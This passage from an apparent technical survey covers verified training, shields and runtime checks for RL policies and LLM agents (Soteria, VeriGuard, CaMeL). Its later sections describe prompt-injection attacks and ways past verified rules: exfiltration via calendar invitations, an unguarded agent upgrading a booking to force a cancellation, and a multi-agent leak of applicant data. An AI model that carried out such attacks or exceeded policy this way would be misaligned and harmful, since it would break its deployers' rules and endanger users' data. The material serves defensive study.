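The researchers also looked for real failures and found them in two of the VIPER trees. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including a failure. The original VIPER proof for CartPole covered the first 10 steps, and all six trees pass that check.

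The reward in this task measures exactly what the specification requires, which is that the pole stays up and the cart stays on its track. Return still failed to predict safety, because good results from many starting states masked the failures from a few.

### Corrections and checks in grid worlds

VESPA changes where training episodes begin, and the policy learns better actions through reward. Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification*, use counterexamples more directly. Their method borrows from imitation learning, in which a policy learns by copying an expert. The verification tool replaces the expert, and when the policy fails, the tool's counterexample serves as a correction. They tested the method on Frozen Lake, the slippery grid described earlier, and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. It raised success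 rates and cut the number of training episodes by up to 70 per cent.

That figure is the best case, and both games suit the method. A counterexample shows that an action was wrong but doesn't necessarily show which action is right. Ruling out one of four moves in a game leaves only three, but a robot with continuous motor commands still has infinitely many to choose from after one is ruled out.

The earlier study *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) applied the two defences one after the other, without a loop. Its agent was trained to cross a 6×6 grid while an adversary tried to collide with it. Some adversaries patrolled three or five cells around the goal. The most difficult one was trained with reinforcement learning and earned 100 points per collision.

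The researchers tried two ways of hardening the agent. One gave it extra rewards for progress and for staying in places where collisions had been rare. These rewards took the form

$$F=\gamma\,\phi(s')-\phi(s)$$

where $\phi$ scores a location, $s$ is the old location and $s'$ the new one. If $\phi$ is a fixed function of location, extra rewards of this form can't change which policy is best, although they can help the agent find it sooner. In the other defence, the agent took its second-best action whenever the best one led into the adversary's cell. That doesn't rule out a collision, because the adversary moves too.

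The defences reduced the number of collisions. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues then modelled the trained agent's behaviour against the learning adversary as a Markov chain and used the model checker PRISM to calculate, for example, the chance that the agent reaches its goal within 100 steps. A collision ends the episode, so reaching the goal also means avoiding the adversary.

The chain's states record the agent's position but not the adversary's, so its probabilities can only summarise how the agent behaved against this adversary. They would be wrong if the adversary learned a new strategy. The check also came after training, to measure how well the defences worked, and its results were not used to train the policy.

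### Finding whole regions of failures

A counterexample loop can also train the certificate instead of the policy. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, keep a simple controller fixed and train a small network $V$ to mark the states from which that controller stays safe. If $h(x)\le 0$ means that state $x$ is safe now, and $g(x)$ is the next state, the network must satisfy

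$$V(x)\le 0\ \Rightarrow\ h(x)\le 0\quad\text{and}\quad V(g(x))\le 0$$

for every $x$. As with a barrier function, a run that starts in the marked region then never leaves it. A network that marks no states at all also meets the condition, so a useful certificate has to mark as many of the truly safe states as possible.

An earlier method searched for violations with a gradient attack and called a verifier when the attack found none. The attack searched only near its starting points, so it could miss violations elsewhere. The verifier then took a long time to find one, training corrected it, and the cycle repeated.

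Clement and colleagues look for whole regions of violations. They sample states across the whole space, label each one as a violation or not, and train a collection of decision trees to predict the labels. The boxes that the trees mark as violating should cover a chosen share of all violations, such as 95 per cent. They then draw states from these boxes, check that each is a real violation, and train the policy on them. The boxes only guide training, so a complete verifier still has to prove that the final network has no violations.

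The table gives the average share of truly safe states that the certificate covered, and the total time to obtain it, over three runs per task.

| Task | State variables | Covered, attack search (%) | Covered, region search (%) | Minutes, attack search | Minutes, region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 4 | 2 |
| Steering round an obstacle | 3 | 94.3 | 94.6 | 97 | 21 |
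| Pole on a cart | 4 | 45.9 | 45.0 | 139 | 33 |
| Model racing car | 4 | No certificate in 150 | 61.6 | – | 29 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0 | 69.9 | 133 | 29 |

The region search was faster on every task, and on the robot arm it also certified a much larger region. It did slightly worse with the pole on a cart, where the violations have curved boundaries that boxes fit badly. The region search needed about 2,100 rounds of training to produce a certificate for the robot arm, while uniform random sampling, which also covers the whole space, failed to produce one within 5,000.

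The certified region can serve as a runtime check that hands control to the fixed controller when the car is about to leave the region. In five simulated races, the ordinary controller collided with an obstacle every time without the check and never with it. The fixed controller driving alone collided four times. The proof treats the width of the free track as constant, but obstacles narrow it, which may explain these collisions.

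### Training on the bound

In 2021 Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, used verification bounds to train policies for video games and simulated robots. Their method, RADIAL-RL, mixes two losses:

$$L=\kappa\,L_{\text{normal}}+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

The constant $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets how much normal performance counts relative to resistance.

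For deep Q-networks, interval bounds give the lowest and highest value the network might assign to each action when an attacker makes small changes to the observation. The attacker can change the agent's choice only if these ranges overlap. Let $a$ be the chosen action, $\underline Q(a)$ its lowest value, $\overline Q(y)$ the highest value of another action $y$, and $D(y)$ the amount by which $a$ is better than $y$ without an attack, or 0 if it isn't better. The loss for one observation is then

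$$L_{\text{adv}}=\sum_y D(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \overline Q(y)-\underline Q(a)+\tfrac12 D(y)\right)$$

Suppose braking has a normal value of 10 and a lowest value of 7, while driving on has a normal value of 4 and a highest value of 8. Then $D=6$ and the loss is $6\times(8-7+3)=24$. Gentler braking, with a normal value of 9.9 and a highest value of 13, overlaps braking's range far more, but its loss is only about 0.6 because choosing it by mistake would do almost no harm. The smoothness penalty described earlier, by contrast, discourages any change in the policy's output.

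A robot trained with PPO has infinitely many possible actions, so the method can't compare them in pairs. Instead, it takes the lowest probability the bounds allow for each action that turned out well and the highest for each that turned out badly, and trains on the resulting loss.

Oikarinen and colleagues report that their training method used between a tenth and a half of the computation needed for Zhang's smoothness penalty, and that their agents outperformed earlier ones under disturbances up to five times as strong. They decline to call the method a "certified defence" because bounds computed on training observations prove nothing about observations the agent hasn't seen. A developer who wants a proof still has to verify the finished policy on a stated set of inputs.

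A verifier's bounds can also help estimate the worst case over a whole run. At each step, they show which actions an attacker might provoke. Trying every sequence of these actions quickly becomes impossible, since two options at each of 20 steps give over a million sequences. A faster test follows a single run in which the agent always takes the action it rates lowest among those an attacker might provoke. The resulting score is often close to the one found by trying every sequence, but it isn't a guarantee, because an action the agent rates higher may lead to a worse outcome later.

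### Whether certified training makes proofs easier

In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues argue that training on counterexamples alone often produces networks that are hard to verify, and usually needs a specially prepared starting network. Their version of certified training divides the whole state set into boxes, computes a bound on each, and minimises the average shortfall. If training can't make a box's bound positive, the program splits the box, as in the braking example. The program can also add counterexamples to the loss.

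For a simulated flying robot, verifying the network from certified training took a fifth as long as verifying the network from counterexample-guided training. This is a single result, and it concerns controllers trained together with a certificate rather than policies trained by reinforcement learning. It also measures verification time, not how many states the proof covers.

The benefit depends on the size of the disturbances used in training. In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) compared two sets of image classifiers built from Bernstein polynomials, whose coefficients directly bound the polynomials' values. One set had certified training, while the other had ordinary training with limits on how steeply each building block could respond to its input. For each network, they tried to identify all the images in a small box of input space that the network classified with a given confidence.

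On the widest networks, 2 to 14 per cent of these images could be certified after certified training, compared with 37 to 48 per cent after the other method. But certified training for these networks had used disturbances of at most 0.001, while the test boxes allowed changes of about 0.031. Training that tightens a bound for tiny disturbances may leave it loose for disturbances 30 times larger.

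Albool and Shoukry also combined certified training with PPO to control HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner from the earlier experiments. The robot fell in 8 of 50 runs, which shows that a policy trained on bounds can still fail often. The main experiment doesn't show whether certified training helped, because it includes no controller trained with ordinary PPO.

They then worked backwards from five of the falls to find states, up to a second earlier, from which a fall was certain. VESPA uses regions like these as starting points for retraining. But the proofs hold for a simplified, linear model of the robot's motion, so a state that leads to a fall in that model might not do so in the full simulator.

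### When the loop need not end

A counterexample loop can go on forever even if every round improves the policy. Suppose the braking policy must brake at every distance from 0 to 1.2. With the constant −0.2, it fails at distances up to 0.2. If each round of retraining halves the constant, the policy fails at distances up to 0.1 after one round and up to about 0.0002 after ten. It still fails at 0 after every round, so the verifier always returns a counterexample. If the developer requires braking only at distances of 0.01 or more, the same loop ends with a proof after five rounds.

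The loop must end if three conditions hold: the policy has a finite number of possible inputs, the developer keeps every counterexample, and retraining always corrects all of them at once. Each round then corrects at least one new input, until none is left to correct. A small grid world meets the first condition. But gradient training does not guarantee the third, because correcting the policy's behaviour in one state can make it worse in another.

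A safe policy may also not exist. The robot that needs 1.5 metres to stop, for example, can't avoid an obstacle 1.2 metres away. If the set of starting states includes that situation, retraining will never produce a policy that passes verification, and the developer has to change the specification, the starting states or the robot.

An incomplete verifier can return false counterexamples, which retraining is not guaranteed to remove. VESPA can do this because its boxes overestimate the true sets of states, as in the corridor example. On CartPole, König's team divided the starting states that led to a first violation into 16 parts and verified each part separately. In 16 of 21 cases, every part got past the supposed point of failure, so many of the first violations were artefacts of the boxes. Training on the traced-back regions still helped, perhaps because they lay close to real failures.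 False alarms were rare on MountainCar, where 98.6 per cent of the unproved starting regions contained a real failure.

Developers therefore limit the number of rounds. VESPA runs at most 11 rounds on CartPole and 5 on MountainCar, and it stops early if a CartPole verification runs out of memory. Clement and colleagues also cap the number of rounds, and if the verifier reaches no verdict, training continues without a certificate. With either method, the developer may end up with an improved network but no proof.

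### Why the loop doesn't extend to large language models

No comparable loop exists for the weights of large language models. Developers have no specification to verify against for most of what an email assistant does. To trace a failure back to earlier states, VESPA also needs equations that describe the environment, and none exist for how an inbox fills up or how a user replies.

Certified training would also need tight bounds, and interval bounds tend to widen from layer to layer. If the width doubled at each of 40 layers, a range of 0.01 at the input would grow to about 11 billion at the output. Training on such a bound would give the model almost no information about real attacks. Certified training can slow this growth by making a network less sensitive to its input, but a language model has to be sensitive to its input, because one word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction.

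The closest experiment concerns a far smaller model. Albool and Shoukry used TinyBERT to label sentences as positive or negative, and trained a Bernstein network to imitate its last block and classifier. They varied one word in each of 43 sentences, and proved that 6,320 of the 6,321 replacements they tried leave the imitation's label unchanged. TinyBERT itself kept its label for all 6,321, but the proofs don't cover TinyBERT. They also cover only one-word replacements, and an attacker who can write a whole email isn't limited to those.

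Developers can train language models on failures found by a search, as SecPO does, but without a verifier this training can't end with a proof. Sequent-Prover uses a solver's verdicts to select its training examples, but each verdict applies to one program the model wrote, not to the model's weights.

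## Placing a verified check around an adversarially trained agent

Developers can verify a small program that decides which of a large language model's actions take effect, even though they can't yet prove much about the model's weights. If every action must pass through that program, what they prove about the program holds even when an attack has fooled the model. Adversarial training then matters mainly for preventing harmful actions that the program's rules don't forbid.

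### Shields for control policies

Bloem and colleagues described shields for reactive software in 2015, and Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning in 2018. The developer writes a rule in temporal logic, which can express claims about a whole run. For example, "the robot never collides" becomes

$$\Box\,\neg\,\text{collision}$$

where $\Box$ means "at every step". From the rule and a model of the environment, a program builds the shield automatically. If the policy turns left into an obstacle, the shield can replace the action with a right turn.

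The shield has to intervene while a safe action still exists, for example before a robot is too close to an obstacle to stop. The program that builds the shield therefore treats the run as a game against the environment. It finds the states from which the agent can always follow the rule, whatever the environment does, and the shield blocks any action that could lead out of them.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much computing time this adds. They trained more than 250 agents to steer around obstacles and kept the best five. These agents had collision rates of 0.2 to 0.6 per cent without a shield and zero with one. The shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions but had to check them all, so each episode took 31 to 40 times as much computing time.

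They address this by switching the shield off wherever the policy is provably safe. The sampling version of ProVe, the tool that measures unsafe regions, first divides the inputs into regions that look safe and regions that don't. The verifier Marabou then checks the apparently safe regions and moves any with a counterexample to the unsafe list. That list had about 60,000 regions on average, too many to search at every step, so the program merges neighbouring ones. Merging may add some safe inputs to the list, but this only makes the shield run more often than necessary.

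With this method, the shield ran on 29 to 45 per cent of steps, and computing time fell to between 13 and 22 times that of the unshielded agent. In a second task, where a robot navigates by its own sensors, the time fell from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times that of the unshielded agent. However, Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou check in that task, so the decision to switch the shield off there depends on sampling rather than proof.

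A policy that is provably safe over a larger region needs its shield less often, so robust training could reduce the overhead of shielding. Corsi and colleagues plan to use their method during training but haven't tested that use.

### Filtering when the readings are false

A shield reads the same sensors as the policy, so an attacker who falsifies the readings can mislead both. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, studied this problem for small delivery drones that navigate by satellite. Each drone can speed up, slow down or hold its speed, and should stay at least 100 metres from the others. The attacker shifts the reported positions and speeds, within limits, to make dangerous encounters look safe.

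The study compares two filters. Both first work out the most dangerous situation that fits the readings. If two drones appear to be 234 metres apart and each position may be wrong by 42 metres, the true distance could be as little as 150 metres.

The action filter then checks the policy's chosen action against a barrier function. For two drones $d$ metres apart that approach each other head-on at $c$ metres per second, one of the tested functions is

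$$h=d^2-100^2-5\,d\,c$$

The filter accepts an action only if $h$ falls by at most 20 per cent in the next second. At 150 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, $h$ is 5,000. Holding speed would reduce it to 2,600, so the filter makes the drone slow down, which keeps $h$ at about 5,000.

The observation filter leaves the action to the policy. It replaces the reported distance of 234 metres with 150 and lets the policy respond.

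In simulations with about 65 drones per episode, the action filter made almost no difference. The observation filter cut near-collisions from an average of 0.24 per episode to 0.02. But when the satellite signal was accurate, the same filter raised them from 0.02 to 0.08, because the policy reacted to dangers that weren't there.

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the methods' time horizons. The barrier function covers only the next second, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve encounters between several drones. Overriding one action can spoil the sequence. The barrier calculation also assumes that the other drone keeps its speed, which it may not do.

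The action filter can still provide a formal guarantee about the actions it allows, which a regulator might require. The observation filter cannot, because its safety depends on how the unverified policy responds.

The study gives no figures comparing filtering with robust training. Its policy had trained only on accurate readings, and the authors leave combining the filter with an adversarially trained policy to future work. They expect the two to complement each other, since training shapes how a policy responds to danger and the filter lets the policy see the danger. A filter needs no retraining, but it needs a realistic limit on the error. When the filter assumed too small a limit, near-collisions remained frequent. The filter also assumes that the drones' headings are correct.

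### Checking a plan before any tool runs

For a language-model agent, developers can write exact rules about the order and arguments of its tool calls. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks the agent's plan against such rules, then checks each call it makes.

One of their test agents handles airline bookings. It may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't already flown any part of it:

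$$\forall c\in\text{Cancel}\;\;\exists c'\in\text{NoFlown}:\quad c'\prec c,\;\;\mathrm{id}(c')=\mathrm{id}(c),\;\;\mathrm{result}(c')=\text{true}$$

In words, before every cancellation $c$, a check $c'$ on the same reservation must have confirmed that no flight has been flown. Rules can also restrict where a value comes from, for example by requiring the amount of a refund to depend on an earlier lookup of the reservation. A similar rule would stop the refund agent described earlier from relying only on the amount in the customer's email.

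Each tool also has a contract, made up of a precondition that the inputs must satisfy and a postcondition that the result is guaranteed to satisfy. A language model drafts the rules and contracts from the company's written policy, and people check and correct them.

For each request, the agent writes its plan as a guarded transition system, a kind of flowchart whose boxes are stages of the task and whose arrows are tool calls, each with a condition for following it. For a cancellation, the agent might plan to look up the reservation, calculate the hours since booking, then cancel if 24 or fewer have passed and refuse otherwise.

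Before any tool runs, the program verifier Dafny follows every path through the plan and collects what must be true at each stage. After the 24-hour test, for instance, it can assume that the booking is recent. It then tries to prove three properties:

- Every call meets its tool's precondition.
- The plan never gets stuck. Here, the conditions "24 or less" and "more than 24" cover every case.
- Every path obeys every rule.

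The example plan fails because no path checks whether the passenger has flown. The agent receives the error and revises the plan, up to eight times. Ready-made procedures that have already passed verification, such as one for refunds, make this easier. In one test, 65 of 68 plans passed with these procedures, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

The agent may depart from a verified plan, and if no plan passes the check, it proceeds with the best one it has. A monitor therefore checks every call just before it runs and blocks the call if adding it to the record of earlier calls would break a rule. The agent can then look in the plan for another way forward. Blocking calls can't make the agent do something required later, such as reading back every file it writes. The plan check covers these requirements in advance, and the monitor checks at the end whether the agent met them.

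### Soteria's results and limits

The tests covered 207 tasks and four models, with four alternatives for comparison: no guard, a language model that judges each action, and two runtime monitors that don't use a verified plan. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule. "Best alternative" is the highest score among the four alternatives.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini, best alternative | GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6, best alternative | Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria |
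|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings (50 tasks) | 50.0 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
| Retail orders (114 tasks) | 20.2 | 35.1 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Files and documents (43 tasks) | 2.3 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

With Soteria, none of the models broke a rule on any benchmark. But the test counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces, so this result was almost certain and can't reveal a missing rule. While auditing the results, the researchers corrected some rules and added others they had left out.

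The monitor prevented most of the violations. On the airline tasks, verifying the plans reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash, and adding the monitor reduced them to zero. In five repeat runs of the GPT-5.4-mini test with fewer retries, Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec, one of the plain monitors, averaged 48.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

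Claude Opus 4.6 completed 18.6 per cent of the file tasks under Soteria, compared with 30.2 per cent without a guard if rule-breaking is ignored. Planning made airline tasks about four times as expensive with GPT-5.4-mini, because the agent writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. The file tasks need only one plan, and Soteria cut their cost with Opus by more than half.

He, Desai and colleagues state several limits. The proofs assume that the tools satisfy their contracts. Dafny handles only some kinds of logic and may time out. A plan can't loop back to an earlier stage. People also have to check the rules by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. The tests involved no attacker, so they measure whether agents follow rules on ordinary tasks, not whether they resist prompt injection.

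### A verified rule with unverified inputs

In *VeriGuard*, Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) tested their check against attacks. A language model turns a written security request into a set of conditions and a short Python function that must meet them. The function allows or denies an action. After ordinary software tests, a verifier proves that the function meets the conditions for all permitted arguments.

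The verified function needs exact arguments, such as a list of recipients, but an agent's activity is mostly free text. A second language model therefore reads the text and fills in the arguments. The proof doesn't cover this model. If a prompt injection causes it to report an outside address as an internal one, the function will work as proved and still approve an email that should be blocked.

The tests used a fixed set of attacks covering four types, including prompt injection and memory poisoning. With VeriGuard, none succeeded. The table gives average percentages. The judge is a language model that decides directly whether an action is allowed, without verified code.

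| Model | ASR, no defence | Tasks done, no attack | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, judge | Attacked, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9 | 61.7 | 42.1 | 40.2 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 | 76.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7 | 70.1 | 43.1 | 44.6 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9 | 99.8 | 89.0 | 68.3 | 85.1 |

The protected agent completed 9 to 15 percentage points fewer tasks than an unattacked agent on three of the models and slightly more on the fourth. The judge also stopped every attack, so these attacks are too weak to show what the proof adds to security. VeriGuard's advantage over the judge was that the agent completed more tasks.

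Much of that depends on what happens after a violation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the task stopped every attack but left no task completed. Explaining the violation and asking for a new plan preserved 62.1 per cent of tasks but let 11.9 per cent of attacks through. Explaining the violation and also blocking the offending tool call gave the figures in the table.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

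CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, restricts what the planning model can read. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request but no emails or web pages, and writes the plan as a small program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a client's name, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call.

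If the user of the email assistant asks for an out-of-office reply, the privileged model writes a program that sets one up. The planted resignation email can't add a step that sends a letter, because the privileged model never receives that email. An injection can still change a value or affect which of the planned branches the program takes. The policy limits the damage, for example by refusing to send a private file to an address that came from an email.

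This guarantee comes from the system's design, not from the model's resistance to attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completes a comparable share of tasks. In Nikolaou's test with Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 AgentDojo tasks when there was no attack. Nikolaou didn't run the model without CaMeL, so the test doesn't show how much the defence reduced task completion.

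CaMeL checks each call as it happens and has no natural way to require a later step. CaMeLoT adds a model checker that examines the whole plan before any call runs, much as Soteria does. In a simulated security office, it caught all seven plans that the researchers had made unsafe, such as one that opened an incident ticket and never resolved it. A simplified CaMeL caught only one. The researchers expected this because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

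### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose a hardened model falls to 0.1 per cent of injections, and every attempt has the same independent chance. An attacker who makes 800 attempts succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-0.999^{800}\approx 0.55$$

Adding a fixed rule that blocks 90 per cent of attackers' goals, whatever the model does, reduces the share of goals the attacker reaches to about $0.1\times 0.55$, or 5.5 per cent. The table compares this with making the model ten times harder to fool. Each figure is the percentage of goals reached.

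| Attempts per goal | Hardened model | Model ten times harder to fool | Hardened model with rule | Harder model with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 800 | 55 | 7.7 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| 8,000 | 99.97 | 55 | 10 | 5.5 |

At 800 attempts, the rule and the extra training help about equally. At 8,000, the attacker defeats the model with extra training more than half the time, but the rule still limits the attacker to 10 per cent of goals because it blocks the rest however many times the attacker tries. Training still helps protect the 10 per cent that the rule doesn't block.

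The calculation assumes that the attacker's goals are a random sample. An attacker who would accept any of ten goals can choose the one the rule doesn't block and succeed 55 per cent of the time within 800 attempts, the same rate as without the rule.

It also assumes that the model is equally weak on all goals. Suppose instead that attacks never succeed for nine goals out of ten, but succeed in 1 per cent of attempts for the tenth. The average is still 0.1 per cent. A rule that blocks the nine goals the model already resists adds nothing, and an attacker with 800 attempts will almost always achieve the tenth. Blocking the tenth goal would stop every successful attack. A developer should therefore write rules for the goals on which the hardened model is weakest.

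### How attackers get past a verified rule

A rule may be incomplete. If the developer forbids emails to outside addresses but forgets that calendar invitations can also carry text, an attacker can send the same data in an invitation. If such gaps leave the rule blocking only 60 per cent of goals, the attacker reaches 22 per cent of all goals in 800 attempts. Soteria's refund rule has a narrower gap. It requires only that the amount depend on the reservation record, so a refund of ten times the recorded amount would satisfy it.

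A tool contract may be wrong. Suppose the tool that checks for flown flights returns "none flown" whenever the airline's database is offline. The plan passes verification, and the required check runs and returns the required answer. Soteria's monitor compares each result with the contract but can't detect that a well-formed answer is false, so the agent cancels a ticket the passenger has already used.

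An attack may also use only permitted actions. In one of Soteria's test cases, a reservation didn't qualify for cancellation, so an unguarded agent upgraded the passenger to business class, which can be cancelled, and then cancelled the booking. The published cancellation rule accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup shows as business class, so an agent that upgrades the booking, looks it up again and checks for flown flights would appear to satisfy it. Some of the attacks that still worked against SecPO similarly presented the attacker's request as a normal part of the job. The only defence left against these attacks is the model's own resistance.

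A check can also fail when two protected agents communicate. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system in which one agent reads a database of job applicants, another sends messages, and a third coordinates them, each protected by its own CaMeL. An attacker planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator passed on a summary of the data, and the messaging agent treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user. It then sent the applicants' details to the attacker, even though each agent's own guarantee still held.

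The repair sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0 per cent with the repair. The repair reduced the number of completed tasks, though only modestly with the strongest models.

### Tests of both layers together

To measure what each defence contributes, researchers would need four versions of the same agent: one with neither defence, one with only adversarial training, one with only the verified check, and one with both. They would train a new attacker against each version and report the attack success rate for different numbers of attempts, along with the share of tasks the agent completed.

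None of these studies put a verified check around an adversarially trained agent and tested the combination with adaptive attacks. The SecPO tests ran strong adaptive attacks on a hardened model that had no verified check around it. VeriGuard was tested only against fixed attacks, and Soteria was not tested against any. Corsi's shields and Zongo and Wei's filters protected policies that had not been adversarially trained.

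The attack on Peters-Gill's three agents comes closest to testing the two defences together. All three agents ran on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI may have hardened with GPT-Red or a predecessor. If so, the attack got past both a hardened model and a structural check, through a gap between the agents that the check didn't cover. The researchers didn't repeat the attack with an unhardened model, so the result doesn't show whether the training made the attack harder.
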